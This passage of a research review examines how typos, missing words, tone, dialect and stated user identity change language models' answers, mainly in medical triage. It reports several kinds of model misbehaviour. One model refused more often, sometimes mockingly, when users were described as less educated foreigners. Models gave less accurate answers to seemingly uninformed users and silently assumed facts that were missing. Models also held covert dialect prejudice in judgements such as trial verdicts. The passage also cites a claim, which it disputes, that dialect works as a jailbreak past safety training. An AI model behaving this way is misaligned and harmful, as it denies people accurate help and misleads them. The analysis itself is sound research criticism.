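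In FABLE's results, mechanics, the scale for spelling, punctuation, capitalisation and formatting, had one of the two strongest effects on the quality of replies. Vocabulary had a weaker effect. These results don't really support the paper's conclusion that the gap in quality has less to do with surface mistakes than with vocabulary and the organisation of ideas.

FABLE's results are less reassuring than its conclusion for people who send misspelled messages. The conclusion seems to rest on the finding that replies don't repeat a prompt's misspellings, but a reply can be well written and still be less useful. The main analysis also couldn't show that organisation matters more than spelling, because Zhou and colleagues left organisation out of it (its scores overlapped too much with the others). They included organisation in a second analysis, which compared pairs of requests with similar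 meaning. Organisation's effect there was close to zero, while Mechanics kept its positive effect.

Content, meaning how relevant and developed the ideas in the prompt are, had the other strong effect. Vague prompts may lack information, so a sensible reply could score badly for omitting something that appeared only in the judge's clean version. The user would still be worse off, but a better model might not be able to help except by asking a question.

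### Missing words

*Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) directly compared missing words with misspelled ones. The researchers tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a medical language model that sorts texts into categories and can't hold a conversation. The tasks were judging the sentiment of tweets, classifying medical abstracts by type of disease, and answering questions about medical notes. The researchers added typos, replaced words with similar-sounding ones ("decease" for "disease"), or removed nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

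The encouraging headline result is that performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases (56%), where "stable" means that the model lost less than 5% of its original score. The count of 270 includes the same experiment several times, once for each way of scoring it. There were 72 distinct combinations of model, task, type of damage and amount of damage, and performance held up in 40 of them, also 56%.

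Removing words lowered performance more often than typos or sound-alike words did. Performance was stable or better in 15 of 24 combinations with typos, 17 of 24 with sound-alike words, and 8 of 24 with removed words. The score fell to less than half of the original in four combinations, all with removed words.

Some of the improvements occurred because the errors hid relevant information. One abstract described gallbladder cancer, but its official label was "digestive system disease". The model classed the clean text as a neoplasm (a tumour), which counted as wrong. When the researchers garbled words such as "carcinoma", the model no longer recognised that the text was about cancer and gave the official label, which raised its score.

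Most experiments on this subject test misspelled words, which a spellchecker can fix, rather than missing words, which may do more harm.

Joshi and colleagues' results don't apply directly to panicked messages, however. They randomly removed up to half of the words that carry the most meaning, whereas people in a hurry probably drop "the" and "is" far more often than "tablets". Random removal may therefore exaggerate the harm of telegraphic writing. It could also understate the harm of a single crucial omission, such as the woman's failure to mention that her father took the second dose by mistake. They also didn't compare the results with those of human readers, and a doctor would struggle too with a medical note missing half its nouns and verbs.

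People may leave out facts because they don't know the facts matter. Lou and Shin describe this among people who represent themselves in court, whose filings often omit material facts or bury them in a long story. The best response is often to ask for the missing facts, but Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which models, 41% of the time, instead assumed the missing details and answered without saying so. With the message about the father, such a chatbot might assume that he took a normal dose late, or that he was trying to harm himself, and not tell his daughter.

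The sound-alike results are more reassuring, and they are relevant because these errors resemble the wrong words that autocorrect leaves behind. Other experiments also found small losses. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), replacing words with homophones lowered average accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, even though this can greatly change the literal meaning of a Japanese sentence. *perturber* (2026), which presents a tool for altering test questions, reports an average loss of 0.9 points from easily confused words on a science exam, compared with 2.3 points from realistic typos. Models apparently handle a wrong but familiar word better than a garbled one, at least when the context makes the intended word obvious. Context won't reveal the intended word if autocorrect has changed one drug's name to another's.

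### Why the estimates differ

Liu and colleagues warn that tests on clean text may overestimate how well models do in real use, while Joshi and colleagues describe models as quite robust. Much of this disagreement disappears when both sets of results are measured the same way. If "stable" means losing less than 5% of the original score, five of nine (56%) of Liu and colleagues' MMLU results for typos are stable, excluding LLaMA because of its doubtful baseline. Joshi and colleagues found the same share. The exact match is a coincidence, but the two experiments produced broadly similar results.

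The typo rates are harder to compare. In MulTypo, a rate of 10% means one wrong keystroke for every ten words. Joshi and colleagues describe their rate as a share of characters in one place and as a share of words in another. They also changed 20 to 50% of the letters in each affected word, so their "low" level could garble the text more than the label suggests.

Estimates of how much light typos affect answers to factual multiple-choice questions agree fairly well. At a 10% typo rate, GPT-5.2 lost 0.8 points on MMLU and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 2 points. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of roughly 2% on the same exam for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the 2.3-point loss in *perturber* is similar. Losses of this size would be hard for any one user to detect, though they could still matter across millions of conversations. They are also weak evidence about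 medical advice, which later experiments test with patients' messages.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses from changing one letter in 10% of the words. On GSM8K, a maths test, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos, and to 56.9% with adjacent letters swapped. The strongest models in Liu and colleagues' experiment lost only 5 to 7 points on the same test with typos at the 70% rate.

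One reason is that MulTypo leaves numbers alone, while the program Zhu and colleagues used does not. In their tests, models received swapped-character versions of problems they had solved in clean form, and got 77% wrong when the swaps affected a numeral, compared with 33% otherwise. Swapping the digits in "48 apples" gives "84 apples", and a model that correctly solves the problem for 84 apples gets no credit, although a human reader could do no better. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the original number can't be recovered, yet they still describe such errors as transparent to human readers.

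So part of this loss doesn't reflect how well models read typos. The danger is still real, since someone who types 51 mg instead of 15 mg may get a confident answer about the wrong dose. In another test, Zhu and colleagues damaged either the part of a maths problem that mattered or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Scores fell by 21 points in the first case and 2.5 in the second, so the location of errors can evidently matter more than their number.

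Numbers can't explain all the differences between results, though. HellaSwag is about everyday situations, and heavy typos lowered the models' scores on it by only about 3 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, neighbouring-key typos in just 10% of words lowered four small models' scores by between 7 and 19 points. One possible explanation is that Zhu and colleagues also added typos to the answer options, while Liu and colleagues changed only the question.

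The second experiment's own results also conflict. In the main results, swapped letters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's GSM8K score by 28 points. In a smaller experiment with the same model, test and error rate, they lowered it by about 1 point. Until someone explains the difference, the size of these losses deserves less confidence than the finding about numerals.

The effect of errors also depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models in up to 12 languages and found that typos did much less damage when models judged whether one sentence follows from another than when they solved maths problems. Filler words such as "um" had almost no effect in Zhu and colleagues' tests, but in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) they clearly lowered the accuracy of several small models at writing code. Casual, speech-like wording lowered one of those models' scores on code by 20 points,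 but it did the models comparatively little harm on a difficult multiple-choice exam.

### Larger and newer models

Larger models seem to be somewhat less affected by typos. Among the Gemma models that Zhao and colleagues tested, typos lowered the smallest model's score by 9.9% and the largest model's by 3.7%. Hitting neighbouring keys, which badly affected Zhu and colleagues' small models, lowered the much larger Llama 3.3 70B's score by only about 1 point. Swapped letters still lowered its GSM8K score by 13 points. But *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness among small open models, and a few of them scored slightly higher with typos on some tests.

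Commercial models also score lower when text contains errors. Romanou and colleagues tried several word-level changes, including typos, extra spaces, split or merged words and the removal of common words such as "the". For each model and test, they recorded the change that lowered the score most. On average across six multiple-choice tests, this worst change lowered scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 9.4 for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

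Picking the worst change gives a larger loss than picking a typical one. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Missing information is unlikely to explain the loss, because a judge model rated 99.8% of the altered questions as still containing everything needed to answer them.

Zhu and colleagues found that typos lowered GPT-5.4's scores more when it reasoned before answering, though you might expect reasoning to help it work out misspelled words. When 10% of words had a neighbouring-key typo, the model lost 9.3 points on average without reasoning and 14.7 points with extended reasoning. They suggest that a misreading at the start carries through the later steps. This is possible, but they used only 100 questions per test, so the gap between the two modes could partly be chance. The gap also varied a lot by test, and it reversed on questions about everyday physical tasks, where the model lost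 16 points without reasoning and 8 with it.

GPT-5.4 appears to be the newest commercial model with published typo-test results. There seem to be none for the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. FABLE includes some recent open models, such as Qwen3.8-27B from August 2026, but its main results pool all 34 models, so they don't show whether the newest ones handle poor writing better.

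## Experiments with patients' messages

A chatbot can read every word of a misspelled message correctly and still misjudge how urgent it is. Exam questions are a poor test of this because they measure knowledge of facts rather than decisions about how much care someone needs. The best-known experiment on such decisions is *The Medium is the Message*, in which Gourabathina and colleagues made nine changes to patients' messages. Typos did the least harm on the question of whether patients should look after themselves at home, though the press reported the study mostly as a story about typos.

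### Nine changes to a message

Some messages came from r/AskaDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask clinicians health questions. The rest came from OncQA, a set of cancer records that GPT-4 generated, each with a question from the patient. The researchers excluded conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian cancer, because two of the nine changes swap or remove the patient's gender. That left 147 Reddit posts and 61 OncQA messages.

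Some of the original posts already come from people in distress. The one the paper prints in full is by a 21-year-old woman who had a seizure. A nurse practitioner told her she had only fainted, and her parents don't take her seriously. She writes some sentences without capital letters and ends by pleading for help. So the experiment sometimes compares a troubled message with a slightly worse version of it, rather than a calm message with a troubled one.

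A simple program made five of the changes: typos, extra spaces and line breaks, all lower case, all capitals, and exclamation marks in place of full stops. Llama 3 8B made the two gender changes and the two tone changes. To represent patients with health anxiety, it made the language "uncertain" by adding hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". To represent patients with a dramatic manner, it made the language "colorful" by adding exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really".

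These rewrites sometimes changed more than the tone. In one example, a cancer patient asks whether a rash is a side effect of treatment. The colorful version opens with "Oh god" and asks whether the rash is "really" a side effect, so the patient now seems to doubt that it is.

The typos are crude too. The program inserted or replaced letters at random in 3% of positions, which would add about 25 typos to an average Reddit post of 175 words. It turned "few" into "feWw" and "past" into "pastV", which hardly anyone would type by accident.

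GPT-4, Llama 3 8B, the larger Llama 3 70B, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine, replied to the messages in the role of a doctor. They were prompted to recommend treatment or state what further information they needed. Llama 3 8B then extracted each reply's advice on the three triage questions: home care, a visit to a clinician, and tests or other resources.

### Which way the advice moved

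For each question, the researchers measured how often the model's advice changed when the message was altered, how often the model recommended less care and, among the cases clinicians had labelled, how often it made a reduced-care error. The results are in percentage points above the resampled baseline. On the self-management question, less care means the model told the patient to stay at home after reading the altered message but not after reading the original. The results for that question, averaged over the four models, were as follows.

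| Change to the message | Changed advice | Reduced care | Reduced-care errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Typos changed the advice about as often as most of the other edits did, but they rarely reduced care. The paper's definitions suggest that the first two columns are shares of the same cases. If so, about six of the seven percentage points for typos were changes towards more care, and the changes for colorful language were split roughly evenly between more and less care.

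About 80% of the cancer messages and 60% of the Reddit posts had clinicians' labels, or about 137 cases in total. An extra 1.8% of those cases is two or three patients per model, and an extra 5.9% is about eight. When the models were asked whether the patient should visit a clinician, colorful language again raised reduced-care errors, by 3.6 points. Typos raised them by 1.1 points, which was not significant.

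More surprisingly, lower case produced more than twice as many reduced-care errors as random letters did, even though it leaves every word correctly spelled and most lower-case words are familiar tokens. This is hard to explain if the harm comes from models misreading broken words. Models may treat casual writing as a sign of a minor problem, but the experiment didn't test this.

Overall accuracy on these cases did not change, so an evaluation that reported only this figure would have missed the patients the models wrongly told to stay at home.

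The figures for colorful language may partly reflect other changes that Llama 3 8B, a small model, introduced when it rewrote whole messages. The four types of edit it made are also the four that changed self-management advice most often (swapping gender added 7.8 points and removing it 7.4). Having the model copy out the messages without changing the tone would have been a useful control.

The other reason is that colorful language no longer stood out when the researchers repeated the experiment at temperature 0, the setting that removes most randomness. Self-management advice changed in 24.8% of cases with typos and 25.5% with colorful language, while swapping gender had the largest effect, at 32.5%. The table lists a baseline of 24.0%, although the researchers write that they assumed a baseline of zero. Whatever explains that discrepancy, the evidence that colorful language has a larger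 effect than the other changes comes from the main experiment.

### How the typos became the story

Press accounts of this experiment usually give one figure, 7 to 9%. In the paper, that figure covers changes in self-management advice in either direction. The university's announcement, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported it as a 7 to 9% increase in suggestions to self-manage for all nine changes to the messages, and Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* repeated this. The actual increase was 1.0 percentage point for typos and 6.5 for colorful language.

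MIT News and Medical Economics both mention later in their articles that colorful language mattered most. Futurism's *Typo Negative* leads with typos, and a later Futurism article claims that a single typo makes a model more likely to advise against seeking care, although nobody tested the effect of just one typo.

Judging by the table, running a spellchecker before asking for medical advice would prevent few of the reduced-care errors, because it would leave "Oh god" and "really" unchanged. The emphasis in the headlines matters because it would lead readers to conclude that frightened people should take this step.

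The later Futurism article overstates how well the models could identify women after the researchers had removed all mention of gender. The best of the four models guessed right 55% of the time. Still, the models' advice differed between the patients they guessed were men and those they guessed were women. That fits the idea that models respond to a guess about the writer, even when the guess is little better than chance.

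### Diagnosis from altered cases

The same team ran a second experiment with 1,333 cases from medical licensing exams and dermatology. The models had to name the disease from one of four versions of each case: the original description, a conversation with one question, a longer conversation, or a summary of the longer conversation. GPT-4 played both doctor and patient. The researchers didn't test tone here, because clinicians had written the cases.

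Typos lowered the models' accuracy by 7.0 points on the original case descriptions, 7.3 on the short conversations, 6.5 on the long ones and 7.5 on the summaries. The loss was about as large for the case descriptions as for the conversations, so these numbers don't support Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem.

The task more likely explains the contrast with the patients' messages, where accuracy held steady. A model that has understood a case only roughly can still work out that the patient should see a doctor, but it needs the details to name the disease.

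The losses were also oddly similar for such different changes. Capital letters, random letters and a swapped gender each lowered average accuracy by 6 to 8 points. Something common to all the altered cases might explain part of the drop.

All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these numbers may not hold for current models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) tests small misspellings such as "diabetees", but on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and older medical models. There seems to be no published test of typos in patients' messages on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. GPT-5.2 lost less than a point on exam questions with light typos, so the effect of typos on triage has probably shrunk too. We can't infer the effect of tone from that result.

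### Whether people react in the same way

If doctors also gave different advice when a message became more emotional, the models might be responding to real information. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors and models directly, using 800 texts based on 200 cases. Of the texts, 500 were Reddit posts and cancer messages, either in their original form or with the gender or tone changed. The other 300 presented exam and dermatology cases as descriptions, simulated conversations or summaries.

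The human answers came from 36 American medical students, though the paper often calls them clinicians. Three of them answered the three triage questions for each text, giving 7,200 answers in total. Four models, nearly the same ones as before, gave 28,800.

The models almost never recommended self-management, and they recommended tests and referrals for nearly everyone. The students recommended self-management about 37 percentage points more often on average. Without an agreed right answer, these differences don't show who was wrong. The students often disagreed among themselves, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

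The paper's main conclusion is that changes of gender and style in a message affect models' answers more than people's. This conclusion is based on mutual information, which measures how well an answer to the original message predicts the answer to the altered one. The students scored higher than the models on nearly every comparison.

Unfortunately, mutual information is a poor measure of stability when the answers hardly vary. Suppose that a model answers "no" on self-management for all 100 patients, both before and after the change. It has never changed its advice, yet its mutual information is zero, because there was no variation to predict. Now suppose that a student answers "yes" for half the patients and then reverses a tenth of the answers in each half. The student's score is:

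1 − H(0.1) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

Here H(0.1) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with a 10% chance. By this measure, the student appears more stable than a model whose answers never changed. The real models gave almost the same answer to every patient on two of the three questions, so their low scores are weak evidence that writing style affected their answers.

Press accounts overstate the comparison further. MIT News reports that in follow-up work the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians, and Medical Economics makes a similar claim about physicians. Judging by the dates, the follow-up seems likely to be MedPerturb, which did not test typos, include practising physicians or measure accuracy.

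The students reacted strongly to one kind of change, which was reading an AI-written summary of a simulated conversation instead of the original description. They recommended self-management over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often, while the models' answers barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down important facts, which could matter for a clinic that has a model tidy up patients' messages before a nurse reads them.

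### A better comparison with physicians

The same group's 2026 experiment, *Sense and Sensitivity*, is more convincing. Gourabathina and colleagues recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and tested five models released in 2024 and 2025. The physicians agreed with each other much more than the students had, scoring above 0.8 on a similar scale. The researchers treated the majority view of three physicians who had read the original message as the correct answer.

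The changes of tone were milder this time. GPT-4o made them, with instructions to add at most one or two intensifiers or hedges per sentence and to avoid capitals and words like "urgent". In one version meant to sound uncertain, "Should I be worried?!" became "I'm not sure if I should be worried?" This experiment didn't test typos either.

The main result for GPT-4o is a 10.1-point loss of accuracy under colorful language. The loss is about half as large in the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, which are the fairest test. The table gives the change in accuracy on those cases, averaged over the three triage questions.

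| | Colorful language | Uncertain language | Swapped gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.9 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | −5.4 | −5.4 | −1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.9 | −5.9 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −14.8 | −16.2 | −9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −13.7 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | −0.3 | +1.3 | −0.8 |

GPT-4o showed the clearest sign of reacting to tone. It correctly judged whether the patient should see a clinician for 96.0% of the original messages and 86.6% of the uncertain ones. The physicians' accuracy on the same cases went from 94.4% to 95.4%. A few words such as "maybe" and "a bit" evidently changed the model's answers, even though the physicians judged that the patients needed the same advice as before.

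DeepSeek-R1's large losses are harder to interpret. Its accuracy fell by about 14 points whether GPT-4o had changed the tone or the gender, so some other feature of the rewritten text may have caused the drop. MedGemma's accuracy barely changed, but it was the lowest of the five on the original messages, and GPT-4o was still more accurate than MedGemma after its own loss.

### Too little care or too much

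The 2025 experiment raised concern about models that tell sick people to stay at home. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models instead recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the altered messages often increased this tendency. But some changes made Qwen2.5 considerably more likely to give harmful advice on self-management, and DeepSeek-R1 often made both kinds of mistake.

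The way the researchers asked for advice may explain part of the difference. The models wrote free-text replies in the 2025 experiment but answered yes or no directly in MedPerturb and *Sense and Sensitivity*. The 2025 experiment and MedPerturb both tested GPT-4 and the same two Llama 3 models. When these models had to answer yes or no, they almost never recommended self-management, which left little room for changes in the writing to reduce the care they recommended. Since chatbots normally reply in free text, the 2025 design is closer to real use in this respect, although it tested older models.

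Newer products still make both kinds of mistake. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, on written cases. The service recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that the patient could have managed at home. Such figures also depend on the format of the test, as the title of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) indicates. But they do show that medical chatbots in 2026 don't consistently err on the side of caution, so people with real emergencies can't rely on them to do so.

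### Questions that lean one way

People who are worried about a treatment may ask whether it is dangerous instead of whether it is safe. Their message can still have perfect spelling and contain the same facts. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of framing in *This Treatment Works, Right?* on eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick.

The researchers wrote 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments, one positive and one negative ("Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?"). Both questions in a pair came with summaries of the same clinical trials, so a model had no reason to reach different conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each answer's conclusion from the evidence as a higher, lower, equal or uncertain outcome with the treatment.

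When the models answered the same positively framed question twice, the two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time. When one question was framed positively and the other negatively, they agreed 72.0% of the time. So framing accounts for about 4 percentage points of disagreement, and ordinary randomness for nearly 24. If a patient and a friend get different answers from their chatbots, the wording of their questions isn't necessarily the cause.

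Framing lowered agreement by 3.0 points in single questions and by 7.7 points in scripted four-turn conversations. The effect generally grew from one turn to the next, though not for GPT-5.1. The script also added pressure. The user mentions a friend's experience and online testimonials, asks for confirmation ("that's safe right?"), and finally thanks the model for advice it may never have given. An anxious person who keeps asking for reassurance could produce a similar conversation without meaning to.

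Yun and colleagues expected plain language to strengthen the framing effect, but found no sign that it did. They had a model rewrite the medical terms at about a ten-year-old's reading level, so that "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "womb cancer". Answers to a positive and a negative question agreed 71.9% of the time in plain language and 71.5% in technical language.

This is encouraging for people who don't know the medical terms, within limits. The models were given the right documents however the question was worded, whereas a chatbot that searches for its own sources might find worse ones for a plain question. Two answers can also agree and both lack detail, as Xu and colleagues found for less technical health questions. The plain questions were short, correctly spelled and unemotional, unlike the Reddit post from the woman with the seizure.

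## Experiments with dialect and with descriptions of the user

Experiments that add typos can't show whether a model misread the text or responded to what it inferred about the writer. Two other designs come closer to separating these explanations. One keeps the question the same and changes the information about the person asking it. The other puts the same content into two varieties of English.

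### Same questions, different biographies

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the first design. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. They put a short first-person biography before each question to indicate the user's education, command of English or country, and did not change the wording of the questions.

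The paper appeared at a conference in 2026, but the models tested (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) all date from the first half of 2024.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the biographies. The two biographies for each country differed only in education.

| Model and test | No biography | Educated American | Less educated American | Educated Iranian | Less educated Iranian |
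|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude's SciQ score fell by about 1 point when the user was described as the educated Iranian and by 4 for the less educated American, but by 26 for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4's scores hardly changed with these biographies. With another set of biographies, its SciQ score fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users from the United States, Iran and China.

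Llama's results are hard to explain by prejudice alone. Its SciQ score fell with all four biographies, and fell further for the educated American than for the less educated one. When the researchers used biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, Llama scored about 90% for educated Americans. The scores for the real and generated biographies of educated Americans differ by more than 20 points, although both describe much the same kind of person, so something else in the text probably caused most of the drop. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report no systematic difference between real and generated biographies, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

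Country mattered little for educated users, except with Claude. Its accuracy fell 3 to 4 points on SciQ for educated Iranians, and on TruthfulQA it was 3 to 4 points higher for educated Chinese users than with no biography. All three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA for users with weak English. Claude and Llama were also less accurate on SciQ for these users, though the statistical evidence for that is weaker. Accuracy fell most for users with both weak English and little education.

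Claude also refused more often, but only for less educated foreigners. It declined to answer 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.6% when no biography was given. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of the time for everyone. Claude's refusals also lower its accuracy figures. Across both tests, its accuracy for less educated Iranian and Chinese users fell by about 11 points on average. If the refusal rate for less educated foreigners applies to them, refusals could account for more than half of that drop.

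In their preprint, Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote a refusal in which Claude says the question seems "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". They found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for educated users and for the other models. That percentage appears to refer to refusals only. If so, such language occurred in roughly 1 to 5% of all Claude's answers to less educated users.

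Some of the mockery may have occurred because Claude was playing the person in the biography instead of answering them. One reply includes the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English", and another answers a science question in an exaggerated accent. The prompt consisted of a first-person introduction followed by a question, with no instruction about whether the model should adopt that character. A user would feel insulted by such a reply whatever its cause, but role-play is less likely when someone describes themselves during a normal conversation.

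The biographies also contain some information about writing style. GPT-4 wrote many of them, and it was told to make some describe a person who "speaks poor English" or sound like someone from a given country. So the experiment rules out misreading of the question, but it doesn't fully separate who the user is from how the user writes.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may be part of the cause. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of replies, and raters who know little about a subject may prefer replies that confirm what they already believe. A model could learn from this to give less accurate answers to people who seem uninformed. Their experiment didn't test this explanation.

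### Stated and implied identity

A frightened person is unlikely to begin with a self-description, but a chatbot may already have one, because services such as ChatGPT can store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Without stored facts, the model has to infer who is writing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which models formed internal representations of users' gender, age and education from the style and content of their messages. However, an inferred trait could affect a model's answers less than one the user has stated.

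Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, directly compared the effects of dialect and of descriptions of the user. They gave two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion or politics and asked for a one-sentence response. In some versions, the instruction began with a statement that the user was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In others, it gave no identity and was written in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

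Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be White, but refusals nearly disappeared with the dialect instructions. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect acts as a "jailbreak", getting past the model's safety training.

The paper's own counts suggest a more mundane explanation. Nearly 98% of the "refusals" were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, rather than appeals to a policy. Out of about 2,200 attempts in each condition, Gemma gave 630 evasive replies to the user who claimed to be Black, 116 to the instruction in African American English and 95 to the standard English instruction without a biography. So the biography caused most of the evasions, and Gemma gave far fewer without it in either dialect. Qwen never refused.

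This experiment found no evidence that dialect makes answers worse. The replies to instructions in African American English were also about as close to the original Wikipedia sentences as the replies to standard English. But the researchers, rather than speakers of the dialects, wrote the instructions, with help from a language model. They also changed only the request, as Schmidtová and colleagues did in their translation experiment, whereas a person describing symptoms in dialect states the facts in dialect too.

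### The matched-guise test

Models can also associate a dialect with a stereotype that never appears in a short factual reply. Linguists detect such associations in people with a matched-guise test, in which participants listen to recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. If the content is the same, any difference in the judgements must come from the way of speaking.

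Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the test for language models. They put a text into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given adjective. They then did the same with the other version of the text. For the chest pain example from earlier, the score for "lazy" would be:

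association = log [ P("lazy" after "his chest be hurting") ÷ P("lazy" after "his chest hurts regularly") ]

A positive score means that the model links the adjective more strongly with the dialect. The prompt never mentions race.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on two sets of tweets. The first set had 2,019 tweets by real people in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard English. The second had 2,000 tweets in each variety that didn't match in content, because people who speak differently often talk about different things.

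The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". The hidden associations also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For GPT-4 alone, the figures were 49.8% and 35.3%.

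Larger models processed the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. This is good evidence that misreading the dialect doesn't cause the prejudice, because if it did, the prejudice should have shrunk as processing improved.

However, Hofmann and colleagues measured models' judgements about speakers, not the quality of the answers speakers received. A model that links a dialect with laziness might still give the right dose to someone who uses that dialect. The danger is more obvious when the answer depends on a judgement about the person, such as whether they are exaggerating their pain or can follow instructions at home.

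Later work has mostly repeated the main result. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world in housing scenarios. Nine of them linked African American English with more negative adjectives when the speaker was a potential neighbour, and all ten did when the speaker was a potential roommate. No model did this in either scenario for a variety labelled NSE, apparently Nigerian Standard English, and only three did when the speaker was a potential tenant. The models therefore don't seem to link every departure from American English with more negative adjectives.

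*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model compares two texts directly. In the original study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave entirely positive descriptions of African Americans when the prompt named the group openly, but in *Aligning to What?* (2025), all the models gave unfavourable descriptions even with such prompts.

### How speakers rate the replies

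In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether dialect speakers get worse answers. They sent GPT-3.5 about 50 messages in each of ten varieties of English, including Indian, Jamaican, Nigerian and Scottish English. Native speakers had written the messages as ordinary letters, text messages or social media posts. Other native speakers of each variety then rated the replies on five-point scales.

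Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties scored 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for comprehension. Raters therefore saw a larger difference in attitude than in comprehension. They also rated the replies to the eight varieties 10% more respectful, which is hard to reconcile with the other ratings. Stereotyping was no worse for African American English than for the standard varieties, although most research on dialect bias concerns that dialect.

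These comparisons are less controlled than a matched-guise test. The American and British messages came from Reddit, while the Indian and Jamaican ones were personal letters, so the model was replying to different content. Each group of raters also judged only its own variety, and a Jamaican rater may have had a different idea of condescension from an American one. But few other results come from people reading replies to their own kind of English.

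Fleisig and colleagues also measured how much the models' replies mirrored the writer's dialect. GPT-3.5's replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of American English, but only 3% of those of African American English and 2% of those of Jamaican English. When GPT-3.5 was asked to copy the writer's style, it understood the writer less well and its replies contained more stereotyping. Given the same request, GPT-4 showed better comprehension than GPT-3.5, but raters found 18% more stereotyping in its replies. The study didn't test GPT-4 without that request.

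### Reasoning in African American English

For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in their own dialect without changing the content. The problems covered programming, logic, maths and planning, and had known answers. The speakers checked each other's versions for naturalness, and people who didn't speak the dialect checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. The resulting test, ReDial, measures only accuracy.

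The average score across all the models fell from 59.7% in standard English to 52.9% in the dialect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86.5% to 81.0%, and an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fell from 89.2% to 86.6%.

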